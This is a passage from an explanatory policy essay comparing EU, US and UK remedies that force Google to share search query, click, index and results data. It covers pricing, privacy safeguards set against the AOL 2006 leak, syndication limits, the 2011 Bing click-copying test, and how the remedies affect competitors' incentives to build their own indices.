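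The price depends on what sharing the data costs Google, not on what the data is worth to a competitor. Google can recover the cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital required. Recipients split the common costs. In a hypothetical case where setting up the system costs €20 million, each company would pay €2 million if ten applied in time, or €5 million if only four did. Google can ask for an extra margin from recipients that run very large search services, who may include OpenAI, but not from small and medium-sized companies.

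Each recipient can have the data for up to five years, and each record arrives at least seven days after the search. The delay makes the data nearly useless for ranking pages about a shooting or an election result on the day it happens, so each recipient must develop its own way to handle breaking news. Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. They can't pass it on, train general-purpose AI models on it, or use it to systematically reproduce Google's results.

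### Google's privacy appeal

Google has to start sharing the data in January 2027. On 29 September 2026 it said that it had appealed to the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, argues that people ask Google about illnesses and relationships, and that sharing those searches without enough protection could do "irreversible harm" (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

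*Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) also quotes objections from Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google. He says that hackers could target the data once it leaves Google's data centres, and that most of the companies asking for it aren't European. Google had already complained about "unfamiliar companies" receiving the data when the Commission announced the decision, according to Fortune's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals by 2027* (2026).

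The worry has a well-known precedent. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia because all her searches carried the same number and together revealed her surname and where she lived.

The Commission's method removes the feature that made this possible. Google must strip out exact times and anything that connects one person's searches to one another. It must also drop unusually long queries and, because a single query could be revealing by itself, any that contain rare terms, such as a full name or a street address. Every remaining record must match at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. The contracts and audits are meant to deal with the remaining risk.

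These safeguards are much stronger than AOL's, and no recipient gets anyone's search history, so Google's phrase "people's private search history" is misleading. Google also has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome. But Google is right that anonymised data can leak, and the number of companies holding copies matters. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) leaves room to change the method in response to independent tests. If outside researchers tried to identify people in the finished dataset, their results would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

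The safeguards also limit how much the shared data can improve search quality. An invented product name like Ulvexa is a rare term, so Google would probably have to remove searches for it from the data. The data will therefore help competitors least with data voids, where an index is easiest to manipulate.

### The American remedies

The American court went further and ordered Google to share some data about its index and to sell its search results. The court had found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and it issued its remedies opinion in September 2025. The final judgment followed on 5 December and set up a six-year framework, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). In the accompanying opinion, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that limiting Google's contracts would not be enough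 unless Google also disclosed index information, shared user data and gave access to its results. He had declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

"Qualified competitors" can buy the index data once, at marginal cost. The data is essentially a list of the pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last crawled each one, but not the pages' text. According to press reports collected in Tsai's *Google Search Remedies*, Mehta expected the list to help competitors find valuable pages and crawl them more efficiently. This addresses the long-tail problem Turley described at the trial. But a list provided only once goes out of date, and it omits any page missing from Google's index.

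Google must also share some of the data it collects from users' searches and clicks, but not advertising data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia says it narrowed these datasets to match the conduct it had found illegal.

Syndication, the third measure, means supplying search results for another company to show. For five years, a qualified competitor can buy Google's ranked results at market rates, on terms at least as good as Google gives its other partners. In the first year it can use them for up to 40% of its queries, according to FindLaw, and the limit then falls to encourage the competitor to develop its own search. Google may impose ordinary commercial restrictions on use. If those include the usual bans on storing or reordering results, a competitor could display Google's list but not merge it with another list.

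The effect on concentration depends on where the competitor got its results before. Suppose two assistants each handle half of all searches, one with Google's index and the other with its own. There are two effective suppliers. If the second assistant starts buying 40% of its results from Google, Google's share rises to 70% and the effective number of suppliers falls to 1.7. If the second assistant had previously bought all its results from Google, cutting that to 40% would raise the effective number from 1 to 1.7.

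The parties disagreed about who should qualify to receive the data. Courthouse News reports that the Justice Department asked Judge Mehta in October 2025 not to restrict too tightly who could become a qualified competitor. Google (2025) argued in a brief that the government's proposals contradicted the court's opinion, including on whether a recipient could sell the data. Resale could help small developers that don't qualify, but it would also mean that more companies hold the data.

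The case is now before an appeals court. In July 2026 the government asked the court to uphold the finding that Google had monopolised search, but to reverse the decision letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). If the court overturned the monopoly finding, the data-sharing and syndication requirements would lose their legal basis.

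### British measures

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has concentrated on users and publishers. Besides the rules on publisher opt-outs, it required Google in June 2026 to let people transfer their own search data to authorised companies, such as services that offer personalised discounts. A competitor could learn something from this data, but it would cover only people who choose to transfer it, and they may not be typical users.

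In January 2026 the authority also proposed that Android phones and Chrome show choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine. A choice screen transfers no data, and it may not increase the number of indices people use, because someone who switches from Google to Startpage, for example, may still get Google's results. Mehta rejected mandatory choice screens in the American case.

| Order | Index data | Query and click data | Google's results |
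|---|---|---|---|
| EU, July 2026 | None | Yes, for up to five years | Past positions only |
| US, December 2025 | A one-time list of pages | A limited set | Yes, for a falling share of queries |
| UK, June 2026 | None | A user's own data, if the user transfers it | None |

### Copies of Google or independent rankings

Syndication is designed to copy another search engine's results. A competitor that uses the American page list still has to fetch and rank every page, so it produces its own results. Query and click data could lead to either outcome, depending on how a recipient uses it.

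A 2011 incident shows how rankings can spread from one search engine to another through clicks. Google's engineers attached unrelated pages to about 100 nonsense queries, then searched for them on laptops with Microsoft's browser and toolbar and clicked the planted results. Within weeks, Bing was returning the same pages for seven to nine of the queries. Microsoft replied that it used clicks from people who had agreed to share them as one of many signals. The two accounts are compatible, because Bing had almost no other signal for a nonsense word, so a few clicks determined the ranking. They would have mattered much less for an ordinary query.

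The European order should prevent that kind of copying, because Google has to remove queries with rare terms. On common queries, clicks still favour pages that Google already ranks highly, so a ranker trained on them learns some of Google's preferences. A recipient can partly correct for this. If people look at the first result three times as often as the fifth, it can count each click on the fifth three times. But it can't correct for pages that Google never showed, because nobody had the chance to click on them.

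The ban on systematic reproduction of Google's results stops a recipient from storing Google's top ten for each query. It is harder to apply to a neural network that was trained on billions of clicks and tends to rank pages as Google does. Some similarity is legitimate, since a good search engine should put the tax office first for a question about tax forms. A recipient with its own crawler could still include pages that Google has dropped, which would give their owners another chance to reach an assistant even if the two rankings were similar.

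### Incentives to build

The case for sharing data is that a competitor can't get enough of it by working harder, because a search engine with more users sees more clicks, which improve its results and attract more users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supports the European measures for this reason and suggests them as a model for other countries. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) makes a more modest claim in its title, that the American measures can succeed even if Google stays in first place. That is the right standard for AI answers, because an assistant needs a second index good enough to expose omissions or errors in the first, even if that index doesn't lead the market.

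The National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling* argues that sharing Google's entire index would have created privacy and security risks, and would have been disproportionate when chatbots were already changing the search market. A familiar economic objection is that if a company can buy Google's results cheaply, it has less reason to spend years on a crawler, and Google has less reason to improve results that its competitors will also receive.

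Both orders try to limit this effect. The American order lowers the syndication limit over time and makes recipients pay market rates. The European order ends each recipient's access after five years and leaves Google's algorithm private. The objection is strongest against syndication, since a company that buys finished results can postpone building its own index. It is weak against click data and page lists, which are of little use to a company without an index. Brave built its index while it could still buy results from Bing, so access to another company's results doesn't always remove the incentive to build. But many other developers relied on the Bing API until it closed and had not built an index of their own.
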